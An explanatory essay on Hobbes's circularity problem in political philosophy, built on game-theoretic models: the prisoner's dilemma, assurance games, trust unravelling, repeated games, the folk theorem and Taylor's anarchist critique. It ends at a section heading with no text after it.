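# Can a sovereign emerge among self-interested agents without a trusted enforcer? Hobbes's problem in repeated games

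## What is Hobbes's problem?

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who held that people need a government with almost unlimited power, because without one they would live in something close to permanent war. His best-known book, *Leviathan* (1651), dates from the English Revolution and is a founding text of social contract theory, the family of views that explain or justify the state by an agreement among the people who live under it. In the introduction, Hobbes compares the state to an artificial man. He says the covenants that first joined its parts together resemble God's words "let us make man".

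Hobbes's account of how a state forms depends on covenants, but elsewhere in *Leviathan* he argues that covenants have almost no force unless some power stands ready to punish whoever breaks them. The agreement that creates the state would therefore need a state to enforce it. Philosophers and economists still argue about whether people without a state could create one this way, now mostly using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

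A sovereign, in this debate, is a person or body that the members of a group obey and that can punish any of them. The state of nature is Hobbes's name for life with no common power to enforce agreements. The people in it are self-interested in a fairly loose sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, scholars now widely reject the old reading that Hobbes thought people act only for their own benefit. Hobbes's problem arises even on the weaker view that Mikelman (2014) attributes to him in *Electing the Leviathan*: most people, most of the time, care mainly about their own well-being, and almost everyone is strongly averse to dying.

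### From equality to war

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but thinks the differences matter little, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by teaming up with others in the same danger. It follows that nobody is safe, and that nobody is strong enough to master everyone else alone.

People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want the same thing they become enemies. Anyone who plants or builds must expect others to come in force and take it. The reasonable precaution is to overpower others first, which Hobbes calls anticipation. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake, which forces even those who would be content with modest holdings to expand, because they could not survive for long by only defending themselves. Hobbes sorts the causes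 of quarrel into competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory.

The resulting "war of every man against every man" is a standing readiness to fight, and need not involve much actual fighting. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. This readiness does the damage, because nobody will farm, build or trade without some confidence of keeping the proceeds. Hobbes calls life in that condition "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short".

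In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes argues that reason requires everyone to seek peace where there is hope of it, and to give up the right to take whatever they like, provided that others do the same. Because a person who disarms alone is exposed to attack, peace has to be an exchange. Hobbes calls any mutual transfer of rights a contract, and he calls it a covenant when at least one side performs later and must be trusted in the meantime.

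Covenants fail in the state of nature, especially when neither side performs immediately. The party that performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to hold back ambition, greed and anger unless people fear some coercive power. Hobbes writes that the first performer "does but betray himselfe to his enemy", and so the covenant is void upon any reasonable suspicion.

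Hobbes adds that the suspicion must rest on something new, since a fear that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing. Read alone, this would leave many covenants valid without a sovereign. He mostly rules this out in chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, where he says that nobody can remove the cause of the fear while people remain in their natural condition, and that "the Validity of Covenants begins not but with the Constitution of a Civill Power". He makes an exception when the other party has already performed, as when a captor releases a prisoner who has promised a ransom. Hobbes thinks such a promise binds even in the state of nature, and he defends keeping it as reasonable against an imagined sceptic, the Foole.

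### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory helps explain why the first performer is in trouble. The players are the people who choose. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do, and payoffs are numbers showing how much each player values each outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no one gains by changing only their own. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. Such an agreement must be an equilibrium of the game the parties are actually playing.

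Suppose A and B have promised not to attack each other. Each can keep the promise (cooperate) or break it (defect). The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A either way, and likewise for B, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer 3 each to 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is the same if A moves first. B would respond to cooperation by defecting, to get 5 rather than 3, so A, anticipating this, defects too.

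People who cannot trust each other not to attack have no better reason to trust each other's promises not to attack. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* show this with two tables, one for the choice between attacking first and waiting, the other for the choice between breaking and keeping a non-aggression pact. The outcomes rank in the same order in both, so the promise does not change the incentive to attack.

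A sovereign changes the payoffs by punishing defectors. Suppose the sovereign catches a defector with probability q and imposes a penalty f. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 5 − qf on average, which is worse than the 3 from cooperating when qf is greater than 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − qf on average and cooperating yields 0, so cooperating is better when qf is greater than 1. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. If the sovereign catches only half of all defectors, the penalty itself must exceed 4. Hobbes states the same condition in chapter 15, where he calls for a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenant. The threat of punishment also removes the defensive reason to strike first, because A has less to fear from B when the sovereign could punish B for attacking.

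The analysis so far covers a single meeting. When the same players meet repeatedly, they weigh the next round's payoff relative to this round's by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. It is high for patient players who expect to keep meeting, and low for impatient players or those who may never meet again. A steady payoff of 3 per round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), while permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − δ). These come to 30 and 10 when δ = 0.9, and to 6 and 2 when δ = 0.5. The prospect of losing the larger stream is the obvious alternative to a sovereign's force as a reason to cooperate.

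Scholars disagree about whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right model of the state of nature. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues for a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if sure that the other will.

### How the sovereign is supposed to arise

In chapter 17, Hobbes considers some less drastic remedies and rejects them. A few families who band together are not secure, because when numbers are small, a slight addition to either side decides the battle, which invites attack. The number needed for security depends on the enemy they fear. A large crowd is also insecure if each member follows their own judgement, since they will get in one another's way and fight among themselves once the common enemy has gone. He concludes that people must confer "all their power and strength" on one man or one assembly.

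A sovereign can arise in two ways. In a commonwealth by acquisition, people submit to a conqueror who has their lives in his power. In a commonwealth by institution, they agree among themselves to submit to someone of their choosing. Hobbes argues in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, that fear drives both, since people who institute a sovereign do so because they fear one another, whereas the conquered fear the sovereign himself. He adds that the sovereign has the same rights in either case.

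In institution, each person covenants with every other to authorise the same man or assembly and to give up to it the right of governing themselves, on condition that the other does the same. To authorise someone is to accept their acts as one's own. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, Hobbes adds that people covenant to accept whomever the majority picks. Those who voted for someone else must accept the choice or remain in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy them without injustice.

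Hobbes's sovereign promises nothing, partly for the legal reason that before the covenant the crowd is not yet a single person with whom anyone could contract. Hobbes also argues, more practically, that if a ruler held power on conditions and subjects alleged a breach, no judge could settle the quarrel and everyone would return to fighting. He says that people who think a monarch rules on conditions have missed the easy truth that covenants are "but words, and breath" and have no force except what they get from the public sword.

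Hobbes provides little more than that. Mikelman counts roughly two paragraphs on the details of the agreement in all of *Leviathan*, nearly a chapter apart.

### The circle

The founding covenant looks much like the kind that Hobbes has already declared void. At the assembly, people only promise to pay taxes, hand over weapons and help arrest neighbours later, on condition that everyone else does the same, and no power yet exists to make them. Hobbes argues that no promise to the subjects binds the sovereign, because words alone are too weak to bind anyone, but the same premise seems to release the subjects from their promises to one another.

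The sovereign also lacks the strength to enforce obedience alone. An instituted sovereign is an ordinary person or an assembly of them and, by Hobbes's argument from equality, no match for everyone else. The power to terrify people into keeping the peace comes from the subjects, and Hobbes writes that the sovereign's actions are "performed by the strength of them all". Suppose that each subject waits to see whether the sovereign can punish before deciding whether to obey. The sovereign can punish only with the help of people who already obey, so nobody starts obeying. This is an equilibrium, because a single person who starts obeying takes on a burden without changing the outcome. *Hobbes's Social Contract* (2018), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, describes a social contract as "just a bunch of promises" and calls it "very strange" that Hobbes put so little effort into explaining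 how words become actual force.

Hobbes's contemporary Ralph Cudworth complained that the argument dances round in a circle, as Gazzolo (2025) notes in *Sulle logiche circolari nel Leviatano*. Gazzolo also separates whether a debt exists from whether it is hard to collect, which Hobbes runs together. A debt can exist even if the other party will probably not pay it. The circle can therefore be about obligation (what makes the first covenant binding?) or about motive (why would anyone keep it?). Gazzolo is mostly interested in obligation, and regards the circularity there as something to think through rather than a mistake to repair.

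The legal version may be the easier one for Hobbes. In chapter 14 he distinguishes "I give", which transfers a right immediately, from "I will give", which in a free gift transfers nothing yet. The founding formula is in the present tense, so perhaps the right to govern passes at once and there is nothing left to perform. Moehler similarly describes the sovereign's power as a free gift from the subjects, who contract only with one another. But Hobbes also distinguishes the right to a thing from delivery of the thing, and the present-tense formula does not deliver the continued obedience that a sovereign needs.

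### The dilemma and two ways out

In 1986, Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* and Gregory Kavka's *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* turned the old complaint into a problem for game theory. Hampton opens the chapter *Hobbes's social contract* by asking how people who can keep virtually no contracts could keep the one that institutes a sovereign, and says that Hobbes's argument collapses without an answer. Hobbes himself supplies the other half of the dilemma. He writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that if a great multitude could observe justice with no common power over them, then all mankind could do the same, and there would be no need of government, "because there would be Peace without subjection". So people seem able to create a sovereign only if they can already keep agreements without one, in which case they seem not to need it.

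Any solution requires cooperation to be scarce enough that a sovereign is worth having, but common enough that people can create one. Zenzinger, in *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, tries to measure how wide that range is. Hampton's state of nature contains short-sighted people, who never cooperate, and prudent people, who cooperate with anyone they recognise as prudent. Zenzinger values mutual cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 1, and assumes that two prudent people who recognise each other will make the same choice. If prudent people recognise each other half the time, cooperating with a stranger is worthwhile only when more than 60 per cent of the population is prudent. If they recognise each other 60 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

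Below the threshold there is war, and a sovereign would be useful. But as people get better at recognising each other, the prudent hold back from cooperating only where they are a minority, and a minority will struggle to force a sovereign on everyone else. Zenzinger's arithmetic understates this problem because it double-counts partners who are both short-sighted and poor judges of character. Without the double counting, cooperation pays once the share of prudent people times the chance of recognition exceeds one quarter, so the threshold share is already down to half when the chance of recognition is 50 per cent. The model is crude, but it suggests that the range of conditions in which a sovereign is both useful and achievable could be narrow.

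One way out of the dilemma is that people's ability to keep agreements need not be all or nothing, and may depend on the size of the group. Ten people who know each other may keep agreements that ten thousand strangers would not. Hobbes more or less accepts this, since his state of nature has room for families, masters and servants, and confederacies whose members rely on each other for defence. But he denies that such groups are large enough to be safe. If he is right, people can be capable of small agreements and still need a sovereign for large ones, and a small group that holds together might supply the power a sovereign needs at first.

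The other way out is to create a ruler without relying on promises. If I expect everyone else to obey a certain person, I also expect that person to be able to punish me, so obeying is my best choice even if I promised nothing. Universal obedience would then be an equilibrium, just as universal waiting was, and the difficulty would be getting from waiting to obedience. Hampton argues along these lines that escaping the state of nature is not a prisoner's dilemma. According to Moehler, Kavka has people institute the sovereign through a two-stage coordination game, in which players mainly want their choices to fit together. People would also have to settle on one ruler among many candidates, which is a separate difficulty.

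Conquest might also produce a sovereign. The victor can already enforce the loser's promise to obey and has already spared the loser's life, so the promise is of a kind that Hobbes thinks binding even in the state of nature. He still insists that the conqueror's right to rule comes from the covenant, not the victory. But nobody can overpower everyone alone, so a conqueror needs an army, and a theory of conquest must also explain why the army obeys. Kraus (1993) argues that the Hobbesian theories of Hampton, Kavka and David Gauthier all fail, in part because the problem of collective action, of getting people to contribute to what benefits them all, is built into the approach.

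### Three questions that come apart

The dilemma depends on an unsafe inference from "people can cooperate without a sovereign" to "people do not need one". There are three separate questions here: whether cooperation can exist without a sovereign, whether a sovereign can arise among people who start without one, and whether they would be better off under it. A village might manage its own disputes well enough and still gain from a court that enforces bargains with strangers, while a warlord might rise easily and leave everyone poorer.

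Hobbes answers the third question confidently, claiming in chapter 18 that the worst any form of government can do to the people in general is scarcely noticeable beside the miseries of civil war or of life without a master. Reasoning about covenants can't settle this comparison between two ways of living. *Myths About the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies* (2024) argues against the whole contract tradition that a theory that justifies the state by comparing it with statelessness makes an empirical claim and so needs evidence. Hobbes did offer some. He doubted that the war of all against all had ever existed across the whole world, but he pointed to peoples in America who, he believed, lived that way in his own day, and to how men used to peaceful government live once civil war breaks out.

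## Why would self-interested people fight without a ruler?

Hobbes thinks that people in the state of nature will attack one another even though nearly all of them would prefer peace. Game theorists have proposed several models of how that could happen, and the sovereign's job differs between them. If people attack because it benefits them whatever others do, the sovereign has to change their incentives by punishing attackers. If they attack only because they fear that others will, the sovereign mainly has to reassure them, which might take much less force. A weak sovereign should be easier to create than a strong one, so the choice of model affects how hard it is to escape Hobbes's circle.

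### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The political philosopher John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the classic example of a prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), compared it to the problem of getting rival states to disarm. On this reading, each person does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so the sovereign's job is to ensure that attackers end up worse off.

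In Hobbes's account, people with modest wants strike first because they cannot be sure of others. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that this fear makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is best even against a neighbour known to be harmless. They also point out that the prisoner's dilemma gives everyone the same ranking of outcomes, whereas Hobbes describes people who want different things.

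Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton used a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead. This is more realistic because people in the state of nature would meet again and hear about each other's conduct. But if everyone knows which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. If there is no known last round, patient players can keep the peace by threatening to stop cooperating, but permanent war is also an equilibrium, and we can't use the model to predict which will happen.

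In the endlessly repeated game, Hampton's short-sighted people cause war because they treat a long relationship as a single meeting. Schaefer and Sohn reply that war would then break out only where fools are involved, whereas Hobbes thought it reasonable to strike first. Moehler objects instead that Hampton's far-sighted people are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would cooperate if they could count on others to do so.

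A simple calculation supports Moehler. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section and δ = 0.9, someone who cooperates until betrayed and then always defects gets 30 in total against a partner with the same plan and 9 against a partner who always defects. Someone who always defects gets 14 and 10 against the same partners. The better plan now depends on what the partner will do, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 2001.

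### The assurance game

In the assurance game that Moehler prefers, each player wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. The payoffs are as follows, with A's listed first:

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Mutual peace is an equilibrium because a player who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 instead of 4. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium because a player who stops attacking while the other continues gets −2 instead of 0.

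Suppose A thinks that B will keep the peace with probability p. A's expected payoff is 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2 from keeping the peace and 3p from attacking, so peace is better for A only if p is above 2/3. If A thinks the chances are even, A will attack, expecting 1.5 rather than 1. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs, but two peaceful people can end up at war because neither trusts the other enough.

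Moehler's textual argument relies on the order of Hobbes's laws of nature. The second law requires people to give up their right to everything if others will too, and the third requires them to keep their covenants. Moehler takes these laws to address separate problems. Leaving the state of nature is a problem of assurance. The problem of compliance, that people cheat when they could safely cooperate, arises only once a society exists.

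The sovereign then deals with cheats like Hobbes's Foole. In Moehler's example, the Foole expects 6 from cheating undetected and −2 from being caught, because the sovereign will kill him. If the chance of detection is 3/8, cheating is worth 3 on average, the same as attacking a peaceful neighbour in the table. Any chance above one quarter makes cheating worth less than the 4 from honest dealing. So Moehler's sovereign still punishes, but most people want peace without being threatened, and punishing a few reassures the rest.

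One objection is that peace seems too easy to reach in this game. If A moves first and B can see that A has kept the peace, B does best by keeping it too, which gives B a payoff of 4 rather than 3. Going first is therefore safe here, whereas Hobbes says that whoever performs first betrays himself to his enemy. Schaefer and Sohn add that people could talk or signal their intentions, and that a model with a peaceful equilibrium cannot show that war is inevitable.

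Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, argues that people would fight even in an assurance game. If they fear death above everything, they will avoid the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, and that outcome comes from being peaceful when the other attacks. I don't think this defense works, because attacking can get you killed too. People this cautious would also never lay down their weapons first, so the assumption that explains the war would make it harder to end.

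### Pride and submission

Hobbes lists glory among the causes of quarrel, but the models so far leave it out. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, adds it to an assurance game in which mutual peace is worth 4 to each player, attacking a peaceful opponent 3, mutual war 2, and being attacked while peaceful 1. If people care equally about their own payoff and their lead over the other person, mutual peace is worth only 2, the average of a payoff of 4 and a lead of 0. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 2.5, the average of a payoff of 3 and a lead of 2. Attacking is then the better choice even against a peaceful opponent, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

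With these numbers, the switch happens once the lead gets more than a third of the weight. Piirimäe built the payoffs from mere rankings, so the exact figure means little. The more important point is that people who would happily live in peace if they looked only at their own lives may fight because they compare themselves with their neighbours. A sovereign would then have to punish people or make status matter less, because assurance about others' intentions would not be enough.

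Concern for status also affects whether people would submit to a stronger neighbour. Gabriella Slomp argues that Hobbes's people prefer subjection to war. The state of nature would then be a game of chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm unless the other will. The timid could submit to the bold without any agreement. Piirimäe objects that Hobbes describes people who fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" and would rather risk their lives than put up with contempt. That is a fair reading of chapter 13, but Hobbes also thinks the conquered submit to save their lives, so even proud people must have a point at which they give in.

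### Doubt about other people's motives

Perhaps no single game describes every encounter between people without a ruler. In Kavka's terms, *moderates* like peace best and *dominators* like successful aggression best. Eggers argues that two dominators face a prisoner's dilemma and two moderates an assurance game. When a moderate meets a dominator, the game is a mixture of the two, sometimes called an assurance dilemma. The dominator attacks whatever the moderate does, so the moderate must attack in self-defence. But moderates cannot tell by looking which type they have met, so they don't know which game they are in.

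Hun Chung (2015) models this doubt. In the model, people know roughly how common each type is but not which type they are facing, and they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. According to Schaefer and Sohn, Chung finds that war becomes the only equilibrium if either there are a good many dominators or people value staying alive extremely highly.

Moehler's payoffs can illustrate both. Suppose that every moderate keeps the peace and every dominator attacks. Moderates need to be two-thirds confident of meeting a peaceful person, so peace among them fails once dominators make up more than a third of the population. If the payoff for being attacked while peaceful is −99 instead of −2, moderates need to be 99 per cent confident, and slightly more than 1 per cent of dominators is enough to make the moderates attack too.

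Schaefer and Sohn object that if life had unlimited value, nobody would take the slightest risk for anyone else, which is the extreme egoism that Chung wants to avoid attributing to Hobbes. The objection works against unlimited value, but a large finite value is enough if we accept a small share of dominators rather than a vanishing one.

In *War or peace?*, Vanderschraaf (2006) uses a computer simulation in which people's preferences vary at random and they learn from experience which choices benefit them, rather than assuming that they reason their way to an equilibrium. A moderate who meets a dominator learns to attack, which gives other moderates reason to attack too. Schaefer and Sohn report that even a tiny share of dominators tends to lead everyone into war, but that peace usually survives without any dominators. The exceptions include populations whose moderates often attack by accident.

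I find this more believable than a model in which everybody calculates perfectly, but a simulation cannot prove that war must follow from Hobbes's premises, as he wanted. The simulation also makes the dominators essential, while Hobbes seems to treat them as an extra cause. He first argues that fear makes it reasonable to strike first, and only then adds the people who enjoy conquest, introducing them with the word "Also".

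### How trust unravels

Schaefer and Sohn try to explain war without dominators in their own model. People meet at random in pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they each get $2, and if both defect, they each get $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. The monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but the players also care about how they compare with each other.

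For most people, the value of an outcome is their own money minus α times the gap between the two players' money, where α is a person's modesty in this model. Someone with α = 0 cares only about money, and someone with a high α dislikes being either behind or ahead. Dominators have a negative α and enjoy being ahead. Each person knows their own α and how α is distributed across the population, but not anyone else's α.

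Exploiting a cooperator leaves a gap of $3, so it is worth 3 − 3α, against 2 for mutual cooperation. A person with α below 1/3 will therefore defect even against a certain cooperator. Everyone else would like to cooperate, but only if the other person is likely enough to do the same. If p is the probability that the other cooperates, then

- cooperating is worth 2p − 3α(1 − p);
- defecting is worth (3 − 3α)p + (1 − p).

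Cooperating is at least as good as not cooperating when p ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6α). Someone with α = 1 needs to be at least 67 per cent confident, someone with α = 1/2 needs to be at least 83 per cent confident, and someone with α = 1/3 needs to be certain.

Now suppose that α is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. Nobody is a dominator, and five people in six would cooperate with a partner they were sure of. Each person can nonetheless reason as follows:

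| Step | Most people who could cooperate | α needed to risk it | Share with that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.33 | 83% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 1.33 | 0% |

At the first step, everyone with α below 1/3 drops out. That leaves at most 83 per cent cooperating, which is too few for people with α below 1/2, so they drop out too. Now at most 62.5 per cent are left, and even the most modest person needs 67 per cent, so nobody cooperates. People reach this point by reasoning alone, before anyone has been cheated.

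In about 69 per cent of pairs, both people have an α of at least 1/3. All of these pairs could cooperate if they could see each other's α, but uncertainty about it is enough to prevent any of them from cooperating.

Schaefer and Sohn prove that the same thing happens for any even spread that runs from slightly below 1/3 up to 1, however few people are below 1/3. If nobody is below 1/3, universal cooperation becomes an equilibrium again, alongside universal defection. So the result doesn't require dominators, but it does require some people who will exploit a cooperator. Unlike dominators, these people take no pleasure in winning. They exploit cooperators because they like the extra dollar more than they dislike the gap.

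There are two reasons to be careful about how much this proves. The first is that the collapse depends on a chain of people, each a little less trusting than the next. If 10 per cent of people had α below 1/3 and everyone else had α above 1/2, nobody in the larger group would need more than 83 per cent confidence to cooperate, and they could all go on doing so. Schaefer and Sohn accept that trust can stop unravelling partway, and describe the condition for total collapse as roughly that the population is not too altruistic.

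The other is that people must reason through many steps and expect others to do so too. The argument requires common knowledge of rationality, which means everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the table, three steps are enough. But if only about 1.5 per cent of people are below 1/3, I count ten steps before cooperation disappears, and after the first three it has fallen only to 95 per cent. People who stopped thinking there would mostly cooperate. A few exploiters are therefore much less dangerous among ordinary people than among perfect reasoners, at least until ordinary people begin to learn from experience what they didn't work out by reasoning.

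In the model, a fairly weak sovereign could also do a lot of good. The person most tempted to defect in the table's population has α = 0.2, and values exploiting a cooperator at 2.4 and mutual cooperation at 2. An expected penalty worth 0.4 removes the temptation and makes universal cooperation an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section needed an expected penalty above 2. The units differ, but exploitation is worth 20 per cent more than mutual cooperation here, compared with 67 per cent more in the prisoner's dilemma. However, universal defection remains an equilibrium with a penalty this small, so people would still need some reason to expect the better outcome.

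A proof that war is the only equilibrium makes Hobbes's circle harder to break. Eggers thinks this doesn't hurt Hobbes's argument, because Hobbes wanted to persuade people who already had a government to obey it, and a war that nobody could escape would be an even better reason to obey. That may be right about Hobbes, but it doesn't explain how a sovereign could emerge.

### Scarcity and disagreement

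All of these models assume that peace is available if people choose it. Eggers argues that Hobbes's war begins where it isn't, when two people need the same thing to survive and cannot share it. Trust cannot help them, because whatever one gains, the other loses. Shortages in only some places or seasons would be enough to make people afraid of each other, and the fear then spreads to encounters where they could have cooperated. Fear also discourages farming, which makes shortages worse. A sovereign can break this cycle by protecting whoever has title to the goods, which makes it worthwhile to produce more.

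But somebody has to decide who owns what, and honest people may disagree. In *Punishment and Disagreement in the State of Nature* (2019), Jacob Barrett argues that we need government mainly to keep the peace among people who disagree about morality, rather than to restrain the wicked or the relentlessly selfish. He draws on experiments in which people contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other. Many pay to punish those who contribute too little, so a group without a ruler may have plenty of people willing to enforce its rules.

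The difficulty comes when they have different rules in mind. Suppose two families both sincerely believe a field is theirs. When one drives the other's cattle off, it thinks it is punishing a trespass, but the other sees a theft that it ought to punish in turn. Both may be willing to keep their agreements and to enforce them even when doing so hurts them, and that willingness keeps the feud going. Harsher punishment by the families would make things worse. They need a judge whose decision both will accept, and who has enough support to enforce it if one of them refuses.

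## Can repeated dealings make agreements hold without an enforcer?

Two families who quarrel over a field this year will probably still be neighbours next year, and each will want the other to help at harvest, keep the peace on the boundary and repay loans. A family that expects to lose all this by breaking its word may keep its word without any judge or sovereign. Game theorists have worked out fairly precisely when this is true. The conditions are mild, although it is less clear how much this weakens Hobbes's argument.

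### The grim trigger

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose two players play this game repeatedly and each sees everything the other does. Both follow a plan called the grim trigger, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever.

A player who cheats gains 2 this round, by getting 5 instead of 3. In every later round the cheat loses 2, by getting 1 instead of 3, and those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating doesn't pay if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which means that δ is at least 0.5. More generally, if T is the temptation payoff (5 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3) and P the punishment payoff (1), cooperation holds when

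δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threat is credible because once one player has started defecting for good, the other can do no better than to defect too.

Repeated dealings also help with Hobbes's covenants, where one side performs first. If A always performs first, only B can gain by cheating, and B faces the same threshold of 0.5. A needs almost no patience, because B would see A default before doing anything in return, and A would immediately get 1 rather than 3. Performing first is therefore dangerous only when the other side has too little to gain from future dealings.

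Punishment doesn't have to last forever, but shorter punishments require more patience. If the players return to cooperating after three rounds of mutual defection, δ must be at least about 0.54. If they return after two, it must be at least about 0.62. A single round is never enough with these payoffs, because the cheat gains 2 today and loses 2 tomorrow, and players value tomorrow's payoffs less than today's.

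Because δ also reflects the chance of meeting again, danger lowers it. Suppose two players deal once a year, care nine-tenths as much about next year as about this one, and each survive the year with probability s. Then δ is 0.9 × s², and cooperation requires each player to have at least about a 75 per cent chance of surviving the year. Hobbes's state of nature is full of "danger of violent death", which can come from third parties. Two neighbours who would otherwise deal honestly for decades may cheat each other because a raider will probably kill one of them before they deal again.

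More frequent dealings would help. If each neighbour has only an even chance of surviving the year, but they trade every week, the chance that both will be alive for the next trade is about 97 per cent. They could split a large exchange into small instalments and easily clear the threshold. This works for grain, but less well for a promise not to attack, since an attack can kill the only person who would have retaliated. The grim trigger assumes that the victim survives to the next round, so when betrayal is lethal, someone else has to punish it.

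### The folk theorem

The grim trigger is one case of a more general result, known as the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. The theorem is stated in terms of each player's *minimax* payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible to whatever they do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, since a player can always get at least that much by defecting.

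A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can reach it by mixing the outcomes of the one-round game, for instance by taking turns or by following a public coin toss. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the classical folk theorem, which says roughly that if the game repeats forever and the players are patient enough, any feasible combination that gives every player more than their minimax payoff can be the average payoffs per round in some equilibrium.

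In the proof, everyone plays their part until someone deviates, and then the others hold the deviator to the minimax payoff forever. Punishing may also hurt the punishers, who might prefer to stop. Game theorists therefore look for a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point onwards, including after someone has cheated.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) achieves this with a milder threat. After a deviation, everyone returns to an equilibrium of the one-round game, so nobody has a reason to stop punishing. Patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than that equilibrium does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the one-round equilibrium gives both players their minimax payoff of 1, so Friedman's threat is as harsh as any.

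Some other games allow harsher threats, but somebody has to carry them out. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 per round while holding an offender to a payoff of 0. Reluctant punishers can be threatened with a longer punishment, those who fail to punish them with a longer one still, and so on. This escalation eventually fails because players who discount the future don't care much about the distant end of a very long punishment.

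With two players, the solution is for both to punish each other simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds and then return to normal play. If either stops early, the count starts again. Each player keeps punishing because that is the fastest way to end the punishment.

With three or more players, mutual punishment may be impossible, so Fudenberg and Maskin add a reward for punishing. The others keep the offender's payoff low for a while, and then everyone moves to a new arrangement that is slightly better for those who punished. Anyone who refuses to punish loses the reward and becomes the next target.

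The reward only works if the group can treat its members differently. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs. Two of them can hold the third to 0, but only by getting 0 themselves, and they can't be compensated without compensating the offender as well. As a result, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game gives each player an average payoff of at least 1/4. The case is unusual, since people who fight over land and cattle are unlikely to have identical interests.

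### Taylor's case against Hobbes

The political theorist Michael Taylor applied repeated games to larger groups in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), revised in 1987 as *The Possibility of Cooperation*. Taylor's players start by cooperating and continue only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round.

Suppose ten families can each keep watch against raiders. A family that keeps watch gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 3 to every family, including itself. A family that considers only the current round won't keep watch, since it saves 10 and loses 3. But if every family stops watching as soon as one does, a family that shirks gains 7 now and loses the whole benefit of the watch later. The table shows what happens if some families never join in.

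| Families keeping watch | Payoff to each of them | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −1 | impossible |

So a group can cooperate even when some of its members never will. But Taylor found that this requires each cooperator to refuse to continue unless all the other cooperators do. Otherwise, any one of the seven families could drop out and get 18 instead of 11, because the other six would continue without it. This means that a single family's failure stops the watch. Every family also has a reason to be among the three that never join, who get 21 for doing nothing.

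Taylor used results like these against the argument that people need a state because they can't cooperate voluntarily to provide peace and other shared goods. If their situation is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can be rational, so the argument fails. Taylor added that states may create the need they are supposed to meet, because when they take over the work of small communities, people lose the habit of helping each other and come to depend on the state.

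The first part of this seems right to me as a criticism of anyone who argues from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The second part is a claim about how living under a state changes people. The games can't support that claim because they hold people's preferences fixed, so it needs historical evidence.

Taylor accepted that conditional cooperation gets harder as groups grow, since everyone has to monitor more people. (It gets harder still if they see one another's conduct only imperfectly.) Hobbes could also reply with his argument from chapter 17 that small groups are too weak to defend themselves, since ten families who monitored one another perfectly might still lose to an army of a thousand.

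### Permanent war is also an equilibrium

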